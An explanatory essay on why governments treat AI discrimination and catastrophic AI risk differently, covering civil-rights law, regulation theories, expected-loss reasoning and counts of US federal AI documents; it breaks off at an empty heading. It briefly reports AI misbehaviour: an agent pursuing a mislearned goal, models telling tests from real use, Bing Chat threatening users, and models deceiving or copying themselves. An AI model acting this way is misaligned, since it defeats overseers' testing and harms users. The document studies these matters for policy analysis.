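# Why governments treat AI discrimination and catastrophic AI risk differently

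## The two kinds of harm and four ways to measure attention

Algorithmic discrimination and catastrophic risk are two reasons governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an automated system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, leads to unlawful unequal treatment by race, sex or another protected trait, or leaves a protected group worse off without good reason. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI will cause mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of control.

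Governments have dealt with discrimination for much longer than with catastrophic AI risk. The United States banned job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and courts and agencies had decades of practice with written tests and hiring rules before they had to deal with hiring software. Catastrophic risk from AI got little attention from governments before the 2020s. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the summit, quotes the summit's declaration on the "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

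Which harm gets more attention depends on the country, the year and how one measures attention. A government can publish dozens of papers on one harm while its lawyers work mostly on the other.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets a résumé filter to discard women's applications. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral leads to unjustified worse outcomes for a protected group, whatever the intent. European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. According to FindLaw's summary, Duke's new job requirements were unrelated to job performance and disproportionately excluded Black workers, who often had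 less access to education.

Much algorithmic discrimination can occur without ill will. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), US agencies listed the likely sources: data that under-represent a group or carry historical bias, models too opaque for even their developers to check, and designers who misjudge where customers will use the product. A tool that never receives an applicant's race can still sort applicants by race if it relies on data correlated with race.

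US agencies have used the four-fifths rule as a quick check for disparate impact since 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women go through a screening tool, and 50 men and 30 women pass. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and their ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the *Uniform Guidelines* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. They generally would not regard the result as such evidence if more than 40 women had passed.

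The ratio does not reflect how many people were assessed. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap is only two people and could easily be due to chance. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is the same, but the gap is about 2.9 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large roughly four times in a thousand. A tool that passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9 and satisfies the rule, even though chance is not a believable explanation for the gap. The guidelines have exceptions for both situations. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), which gives advice on hiring software, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

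Even a large, statistically solid gap is a warning sign and doesn't prove that a practice is illegal. The EEOC says that in a disparate impact case, the complainant must prove, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial and significant adverse effect on a protected group. The employer can then avoid liability by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the complainant can win by proving that another available practice would serve the employer's purposes with less impact.

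The city of New Haven, Connecticut, treated a statistical disparity as if it proved liability. In 2003, 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates passed its exam for promotion to fire lieutenant. The Black pass rate was 0.54 of the white rate and the Hispanic pass rate 0.34. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself unlawful disparate treatment. It found that a statistical disparity "and nothing more" fell far short of a strong basis for thinking the city would have been liable had it kept the results. Employers who develop software have more room, at least in the EEOC's 2023 view, because they may change a tool during development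 to reduce its disparate impact, and development can produce several versions that work about equally well.

The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official timetable, as described by the National Law Review, projected an effective date in January 2027.

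### Misuse, accident and loss of control

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats a risk from a frontier model as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and substantial, and if the model would play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing over $1 billion in damage. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. A bad train crash can cause 50 casualties, but many researchers use "catastrophic risk" to mean something far larger, up to human extinction, so the threshold needs checking wherever the phrase appears.

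In misuse, someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by making a weapon or attacking a power grid. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The system fails at something important, but its operators can still switch it off and repair it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims.

Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, and explain how a system might pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. Whether such an error could grow into a disaster depends on the system's capabilities and its surroundings: how critical the infrastructure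 it touches is, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but that judgement is now dated. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, describes actual harms from catastrophic and existential risks as emerging, though real-world exposure remains limited and the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessment.

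### What "AI safety" has meant

A budget line for "AI safety" may not address either kind of harm, because the phrase has also meant product safety and national security. Product safety concerns whether driving software or a diagnostic tool works without injuring the people who rely on it. National security means protection against hostile states, hackers and terrorists, which overlaps with misuse but hardly at all with loss of control. A government can therefore spend money labeled "AI safety" on testing medical software and securing its networks without doing anything about systems that people cannot stop.

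Officials use the term "AI safety" loosely. The stated aim of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", and loss-of-control assessment is one of five topics in its chapter on assessing risk. In forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British minister wrote about security, opportunity and growth and mentioned his country's AI Security Institute, while an Indian minister tied AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness.

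The phrase has sometimes covered discrimination as well. The 2025 edition of the same international report dealt with bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped all three when it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI directed the Justice Department to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices. A count of documents with "safety" in the title will therefore include a fair amount of anti-discrimination work, and more of it in some years than in others. Other terms are ambiguous too. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 existing frameworks and found, for instance, that "privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

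### Cases that fall under both headings

Even with clear definitions, some cases have features of both kinds of harm. Suppose most large employers in a country screen applicants with the same vendor's model, and it slightly marks down people from one ethnic group. Ordinarily, a person rejected by one firm can try the next, but here the next firm uses the same model and is likely to reject them too. Nobody dies, and the case is best classed as algorithmic discrimination, but people who study catastrophic risk worry about this kind of scale and about a whole economy's dependence on one system.

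A biased military targeting system is harder to classify. Image-recognition software might mistake civilians of one ethnicity for combatants more often than civilians of others, and a resulting strike might kill eighty of them. Slattery and colleagues list unequal performance across groups as one risk and the use of weapons to cause mass harm as another, and this case is plainly both. In law it might be neither, because the job discrimination rules do not cover battlefields and California's definition applies only if the software is a frontier model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 recorded AI incidents, has separate codes for unfair discrimination and for weapons and mass harm, and a coder could justify using either one here.

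### How the two harms differ for a regulator

Most cases are not like these, and the ordinary ones differ in ways that affect what a regulator can do.

| | Algorithmic discrimination | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt | Members of protected groups, one decision at a time | Potentially anyone, in large numbers at once |
| Has it happened? | Yes, repeatedly | Early harms are emerging; the worst outcomes lie in the future |
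| Can it be measured? | Yes, by comparing outcomes across groups, given the records | Only indirectly, through capability tests and expert judgement |
| Who causes it? | Usually an employer, lender or vendor, often without intent | A malicious user, a careless operator or developer, or the AI system's own actions |
| Can it be undone? | Often in part, through compensation or a changed tool | Deaths cannot; a released model may be impossible to recall |

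Discrimination often goes unmeasured, even though it can be measured in principle. Selection rates are simple to compute from hiring records, but the employer holds those records, and a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

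The difficulty with catastrophic risk is timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. A regulator who waits for the first few hundred cases of discrimination wrongs those people but can learn from what happened to them. After an engineered pandemic, too little of society may be left to benefit from the lessons. Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, is an attempt to get evidence without waiting for a catastrophe. It has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

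Blame is also easier to assign for discrimination. The EEOC's 2023 guidance warned employers that they may be liable for a tool even when an outside vendor designed it. When someone misuses an AI system, criminal law already covers the user, but it is unsettled how much to demand of the developer. When an AI system escapes human control, there may be no person who chose the harmful act. Discrimination is easier to remedy, too. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made firms destroy algorithms that they trained on improperly collected data. But no such order can retrieve every copy of an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

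Theories of agenda-setting, the process by which governments take up some problems and not others, start from features like these. The European Union's legal categories of "high-risk" systems and "systemic risk" divide AI risks differently.

### Four measures of attention

**Mentions in documents** are the easiest thing to count. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents and calculates two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those mentioning it that also set out specific measures against it in some detail. If 171 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 57 of those set out such measures, breadth would be 25% and depth 33%. The collection mixes proposed texts with enacted ones, so a bill that died in committee counts as much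 as a statute. It also leaves out most laws of general application.

That omission matters a great deal for discrimination, so **legal duties** should be counted separately. The Civil Rights Act does not mention AI, yet it binds an employer who uses a hiring algorithm. Burrows calls traditional civil rights law "one of the few existing tools" for holding employers to account when automated systems violate workers' rights. Older laws also apply to catastrophic risk, such as those on weapons and computer crime, but they mostly address the person who does the damage. Imposing duties on a model's developer generally requires new legislation. Counting only new AI laws will therefore tend to make governments look less concerned with discrimination than they are.

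**Money and staff** show what a government is prepared to pay for, but the figures can be hard to find. A new institute that tests frontier models has its own budget, while discrimination work sits inside agencies that also handle complaints that don't involve software, and their accounts seldom separate the two. Some work on misuse takes place in security services that publish little. The word "safety" in a budget is also ambiguous in the ways described above.

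**Enforcement** covers investigations, lawsuits and penalties. Of the four measures, it gives the strongest evidence that a government means what it has written. It is also the most skewed toward discrimination, because a catastrophe that has not happened leaves nobody to file a complaint. Even for discrimination, totals can mislead. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues by the EEOC in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That was close to the previous year's total and part of a general decline, but it does not show how many cases involved an algorithm. A low count can mean that employers obey the law, that victims cannot detect violations, or that the agency has stopped looking for them.

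The measures can give opposite results for the same government in the same year. A government that opens a testing institute and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily will score high on money and staff but zero on duties and enforcement. A simple count of mentions would record the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on hiring discrimination as more attention to that harm. But the opinion left the statutory duty unchanged, and its purpose was to narrow what federal agencies do to enforce it.

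## What theories of regulation predict

Social scientists have studied for decades why governments act on some dangers and neglect others. Most wrote about floods, transport or nuclear reactors, but their theories can also be applied to AI, where they make conflicting predictions.

### Problems, solutions and politics

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, spent the late 1970s interviewing people in Washington who worked on health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three "streams" run through government, mostly independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, perhaps because a statistic got worse or a bridge collapsed. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics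 stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Occasionally the three line up and open a "policy window". Advocates who have a proposal ready may then get it passed into law. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's warning that those who miss the window "must bide their time" until another opens.

Two of Kingdon's three streams, problems and policies, are well developed for AI discrimination. Selection rates and audits can show a problem, and specialists already have proposals, such as bias audits, notices to applicants and the four-fifths rule. The politics stream, which includes party control of a legislature, varies most, so on Kingdon's account attention to discrimination should rise and fall with elections.

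Catastrophic risk has fewer indicators, and until the 2020s it had few detailed proposals. Attention to it should therefore depend more on focusing events, which the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful. The most persuasive focusing event would be the catastrophe itself. Without one, advocates have to rely on near misses, warnings from famous scientists, or a new model that startles officials. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 startled many officials, but it doesn't fit the definition because the release itself was not a disaster. Kingdon's theory predicts a rush of activity after each surprise, followed by a lull if nobody has a workable bill.

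The theory is easier to apply after the fact than before it, because one of its streams can explain almost any outcome. It is also better at explaining why policy changes than why it stays the same for decades, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls a "stability problem."

### Policy images and venues

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both stability and change in policy. A policy image is the mixture of facts and feelings through which people understand an issue, and a policy venue is the institution that handles it. When a few institutions control an issue and most people accept a favourable image of it, those institutions have a "policy monopoly", and policy changes little.

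Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s Americans mostly heard about it as cheap, clean progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission controlled it together with a friendly congressional committee. Critics then drew attention to accidents and pollution, which gave courts, state regulators and other committees a reason to get involved. These bodies were more receptive to the critics, which spread the negative image further, and the monopoly collapsed quickly. Baumgartner and Jones found that the image had already become negative before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so control of an issue can shift without a disaster.

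*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts that present competing images of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen praises faster technological growth, and the Distributed AI Research Institute puts the interests of marginalised communities first. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each outlook narrows the range of policies that seem worth considering. Advocates focused on extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile. The study covers only one text per camp, so it can show that these images exist but not which of them officials adopted.

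Officials who see AI as a civil rights problem will tend to send it to the agencies and courts that handle discrimination, while those who see it as a security threat will tend to send it to security services and technical institutes. Staff there understand weapons and computer intrusion but have little reason to compare selection rates across groups. Discrimination could therefore drop off the agenda of a government's main AI body without anyone deciding that it mattered less. But this should happen only where the two harms compete for attention within the same institution. A civil rights agency can keep working on hiring tools while a new institute tests frontier models.

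### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, distinguished four types of politics by who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits. His scheme appeared in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited about nine regulatory programmes, and DeLong's review, *Models of Regulation* (1982), describes it. Three of the examples below come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001); the pensions example is a standard one.

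| Who pays | Who benefits | Type of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian | Old-age pensions |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest group | Telecommunications |
| Nearly everyone | A small group | Client | River and harbour projects |
| A small group | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial | Closing tax loopholes |

Wilson's reasoning depends on how much each person or company has at stake. Suppose a safety rule costs ten AI developers $50 million each and gives 330 million people protection worth $3 each. The benefits total about $1 billion, twice the costs. But a company would hire lobbyists to avoid a $50 million cost, while few people would write to a legislator for protection worth $3.

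Rules on catastrophic risk resemble this example of entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought such laws could pass, but usually only when a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis. Rules on algorithmic discrimination are closer to interest group politics, because protected groups have organisations that speak for them, and so do employers, lenders and software vendors. One would therefore expect a steady, evenly matched fight over discrimination, and very little action on catastrophic risk until there is a scandal or crisis that an advocate can use.

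A law on frontier models could still be easier to pass once somebody has proposed it, because it may have fewer opponents. It can exempt everyone except a handful of developers, who will care a great deal but may find few allies. A law on automated decisions may affect banks, hospitals, landlords and employers in every legislator's district.

DeLong relays another objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs of a rule and who will benefit. Loss of control over AI fits that description. A rule to prevent it would protect developers and their families, among others, if the danger is real, but would have costs and no benefits if it isn't.

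Wilson's book also covers how officials behave once an agency exists. In DeLong's summary, they are often mainly concerned with avoiding catastrophe, and each agency has its own idea of what would count as one. At the Food and Drug Administration, it was approving another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. Deaths among patients still waiting for a useful drug did not count in the same way. An official who tests frontier models would presumably dread clearing one that helped someone build a weapon. A government that had ignored catastrophic AI risk for years might therefore become very cautious soon after creating an office to deal with it.

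### Why rare disasters get neglected

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offers a more specific reason to expect neglect of catastrophic risk. He argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that societies mismanage extremely rare disasters. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they cannot recall something that has never happened. Their concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, which Wiener calls "mass numbing". And the threat of lawsuits deters very little if the disaster would bankrupt the defendant or destroy the courts.

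The public is often more worried than experts about familiar risks, but Wiener expects it to be less worried than experts about rare catastrophes. He also argues that the best reason for acting early is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. This argument doesn't cover uncertain risks where a government can correct its mistakes, such as those of a new hiring tool. Wiener also warns advocates of precaution that a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

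Voters may neglect prevention even for disasters they know well. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential elections in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but on average didn't respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief (an average of $3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million).

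Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Relief goes to particular people, while a levee protects everyone behind it. Relief also gets television coverage, and its benefits arrive while the president who approved it is still in office. Voters can't see the damage that a levee prevented, and they may also care less about the future. Nearly all of this carries over to AI. Compensation for rejected job applicants has named recipients, but when a pre-deployment test prevents a disaster, politicians can't prove that it did.

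Some work against discrimination also falls on the unpopular side of this parallel, because auditing a tool for bias before it goes on sale is a form of preparedness. If Healy and Malhotra's finding applies to AI, we would expect governments to favour lawsuits and settlements over bias audits, and to neglect tests for catastrophic risk.

Their finding is also in dispute. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters care more about preparedness than legislators think. If so, politicians are at fault for misreading the public. Both studies could be right, since a person can favour flood control and still vote on other grounds.

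### What governments inherited

A simpler explanation is that governments do what they already have the means to do. When employers began buying hiring software, the Civil Rights Act and the EEOC were already in place, and civil rights organisations and law firms knew how to bring a case. An official worried about a biased tool could publish guidance under existing law without going to the legislature.

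No government had an equivalent statute or agency for loss of control, so one that took the risk seriously had to start by creating an institution. This explanation therefore predicts more enforcement against discrimination, while attention to catastrophic risk will show up mostly in new bodies and budgets. It also predicts that, among catastrophic risks, misuse will get attention sooner than loss of control, because security services, police and weapons inspectors already dealt with people who wanted to cause mass harm.

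DeLong notes that an agency's early history often affected its conduct years later, and that lawyers, economists and engineers each brought the standards of their own profession. An office staffed by civil rights lawyers will probably keep finding discrimination, and one staffed by machine-learning engineers will keep finding dangerous capabilities. But new leaders can redirect an agency's staff or narrow its guidance, and then the law depends more on private plaintiffs.

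### An expected-loss example

These theories explain what governments do, but not which harm deserves more effort. A simple way to compare the harms is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability.

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them because of their ethnicity. If each of these 20,000 people loses $5,000 in wages before finding another job, the total loss is $100 million a year. Now suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. Its expected cost is $10 million a year if its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and $1 billion a year if its probability is 1 in 1,000. The expected cost equals the loss from discrimination if the probability is 1 in 10,000.

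So the ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and waiting doesn't help much. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 99.99%. A decade without a disaster is about equally likely either way, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred. By contrast, and in line with Wiener's point about learning, the hiring tool would produce 200,000 wrongful rejections for a regulator to study over the same decade.

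Averaging expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. If half the experts put the annual risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 100,000, the average gives an expected cost of about $505 million a year. The pessimists' estimate accounts for $500 million of that, so the result depends almost entirely on whether they are credible.

A single figure for the size of the disaster is also misleading. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that catastrophes tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, meaning that one may be far worse than the typical case. If 99 disasters in 100 would cost $1 trillion and the remaining one would cost $100 trillion, the average is $1.99 trillion, and the ranking flips at a probability of about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

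The sum leaves out some things that matter. Discrimination law gives people a right to equal treatment, so an employer can't defend deliberate discrimination by showing that the tool saved $150 million. The $100 million loss here falls on one ethnic group, but the sum would be the same if it fell at random on the whole population. The sum also leaves out the irreversibility of the disaster, because it treats deaths like lost wages, which a court can order an employer to repay.

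A regulator also needs to know how much of the harm a rule would prevent. An audit requirement that halved the discrimination would save $50 million a year. If the probability of disaster were 1 in 1,000, a testing requirement would have to cut that probability by 5% to save as much. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to US agencies on cost-benefit analysis. Such guidance would tell agencies how to approach these calculations, but they would still need an estimate of the probability.

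### How much evidence should come first

Researchers disagree about what a government should do while it lacks that number. The argument was sharpest in September 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major legislation might do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the risks. They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagreed about whether a dangerous capability would appear could still agree on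 what to do if it did.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study. They give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful missions were good evidence of safety until it exploded on the tenth. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

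Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and concede that these impose some burden, though usually much less than a ban.

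Casper and colleagues also accuse the other side of a conflict of interest. Five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 text, including a Meta vice president and founders of AI companies, had business ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the text carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The broader worry is "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Tobacco and oil companies earlier used demands for more research to delay regulation.

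The two sides are closer on policy than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested transparency requirements, a registry of capable models and reports of harmful incidents. In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others urged governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. The two sides still disagree about whether a government that can't yet tell how large a risk is should hold back from binding limits. They also disagree somewhat about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm.

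People have argued against regulating both harms by demanding strong evidence first, although that standard would seem to favour action on discrimination, which has actual victims to count. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". They also point out that subtle bias in language models is harder to detect than openly hostile statements, so some discrimination can go unnoticed under this standard. Their 15 measures would do little about such discrimination in hiring, because most apply to developers of frontier systems and not to employers.

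### Rival predictions

Later evidence can test these theories at several points where they disagree.

- On Kingdon's theory, attention to catastrophic risk jumps after surprises and fades if no law follows. If institutions matter more, it rises when a government opens a dedicated office and then stays up.
- Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies that discrimination loses ground when security officials take over AI policy. If inherited law matters more, civil rights agencies and private plaintiffs carry on much as before.
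- By Wilson's reasoning, a few frontier developers with a lot at stake can block or weaken safety laws. If the number of opponents matters more, discrimination laws that affect thousands of employers have the harder time.
- Wiener expects experts to worry about catastrophic AI risk more than the public does. If surveys find the public just as worried, something other than public indifference must explain any neglect.
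- If Healy and Malhotra's finding carries over, governments prefer compensation and lawsuits to audits and tests, for both harms. Generous funding for model testing before any disaster would count against this.
- If strength of evidence drives regulation, discrimination gets binding limits first and catastrophic risk gets mostly disclosure rules. Strict limits on frontier models without observed harm, or the repeal of discrimination rules despite it, would point to politics instead.

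## Counts of the risks named in government documents

One way to test these predictions is to count how often official documents mention each harm. Hung and colleagues did this for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These documents mentioned discrimination more often than loss of control, but less often than dangerous capabilities or flaws in AI systems' security. State committee reports, by contrast, often discussed discrimination and rarely mentioned catastrophe.

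### Federal documents

Hung and colleagues sorted risks into 24 categories, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document from 1 to 3 on each. A 1 meant the document did not mention the risk. A 2 meant it mentioned the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures against it. A 3 meant it set out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The six categories below bear most directly on AI discrimination and catastrophic AI risk.

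| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Of these, with detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 (42.5%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 (38.1%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 (26.3%) |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 (32.5%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 (42.9%) |
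| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 (22.0%) |

Whether discrimination or catastrophic risk gets more attention depends on which category represents catastrophic risk. The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals, which 38 documents mention, the same number as mention environmental harm. Discrimination is mentioned in 87, more than twice as many. But "dangerous capabilities", which include a model's ability to deceive people, help build weapons or spread copies of itself, are mentioned in 123 documents, so catastrophic risk gets more attention than discrimination if that category represents it.

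The last row is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, although it would give safety a lead of nearly four to one. It covers weaknesses that let intruders steal data or manipulate a system's output, and most such break-ins cause no deaths. Another category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", appears in 64 documents. It mainly concerns people who delegate decisions to machines and end up disempowered or less able to think for themselves, rather than loss of control.

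The figure for weapons is uncertain because an appendix to the paper appears to mix up two categories. It puts the definition of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm beside the label for fraud and scams, and vice versa. If the labels are right, 112 documents mention weapons and mass harm. If the definitions are right, 160 do, 62 of them in detail. Both figures are higher than the one for discrimination.

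The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some documents more than once. A warning that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, for example, would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Depending on the overlap, between 87 and 171 documents mention unfair discrimination or unequal performance, and between 123 and 273 mention AI's own goals, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Either harm could therefore appear in more documents, but catastrophic risk probably does, since a statement about biased results will often fall into both discrimination categories.

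A mention doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so the last column of the table is more informative. Of the documents that mention discrimination, 43% set out measures against it, while 26% of those that mention AI pursuing its own goals set out measures against that. The second group has only 38 documents, and detailed coverage in six more of them would have roughly closed the gap. Documents about weapons are as detailed as those about discrimination. Even detailed coverage need not create a legal duty, because the collection includes bills that never passed.

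The count also gives every document the same weight. A section on a National Weather Service research fellowship, part of a flood-forecasting act, counts as much as an executive order that applies to the whole government.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks fitting an established regulatory category, such as privacy, tend to be mentioned more often and covered in more detail. Discrimination fits this pattern for detail, ranking fourth among the 24 risks by the share of documents with detailed coverage, but it ranks only twelfth for mentions. A likely reason for the lower rank is that officials who can already use the Civil Rights Act, which the collection leaves out, have less need to propose a new law that mentions AI.

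Hung and colleagues also counted how many documents mention each sector. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security, and 282 of those cover it in detail. Finance and insurance appear in 93, although experts in a related survey rated that sector extremely vulnerable to most AI risks. Real estate and rental appear in 48, eight of which cover the sector in detail. Lenders and landlords make many of the decisions that discrimination law covers, so the low counts for their sectors fit the theory that federal AI policy has gone largely to security institutions. National security's lead may be even larger, because the archive cannot include classified documents.

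### How much depends on the coder

Before using a language model to code the whole archive, the project compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents and chose the one that performed best. That sample is too small to show how reliably the model identifies mentions of AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in about one federal document in 18.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, give some idea of how much the choice of coder matters. They sorted 883 US documents from the same archive, including state and local ones, by main theme. They did this once with each of two commercial language models and once with their own tool, which compares a document's meaning with a written definition of each theme. All three methods gave broadly similar totals for civil and human rights. The results differed mainly in which documents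 were placed under "safety and security" and which under "national security".

The disagreement arises because the definitions of safety and national security both include cybersecurity. Carvão and colleagues picked 20 policies as good examples of safety and security, but their tool gave these policies a higher average score for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). A different coder could therefore get a very different count of safety documents, but would probably get a similar count of civil rights documents.

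Coders also differ over secondary themes. When Carvão and colleagues tested the AI provisions of a US defence act, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave civil and human rights a score of zero. Their own tool scored all five of its themes between 49 and 60, and may err in the opposite direction by finding some of every theme. It also can't distinguish a provision that imposes a rule from one that grants an exemption, so a bill to weaken discrimination law could score as high as a bill to strengthen it.

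### State committee reports

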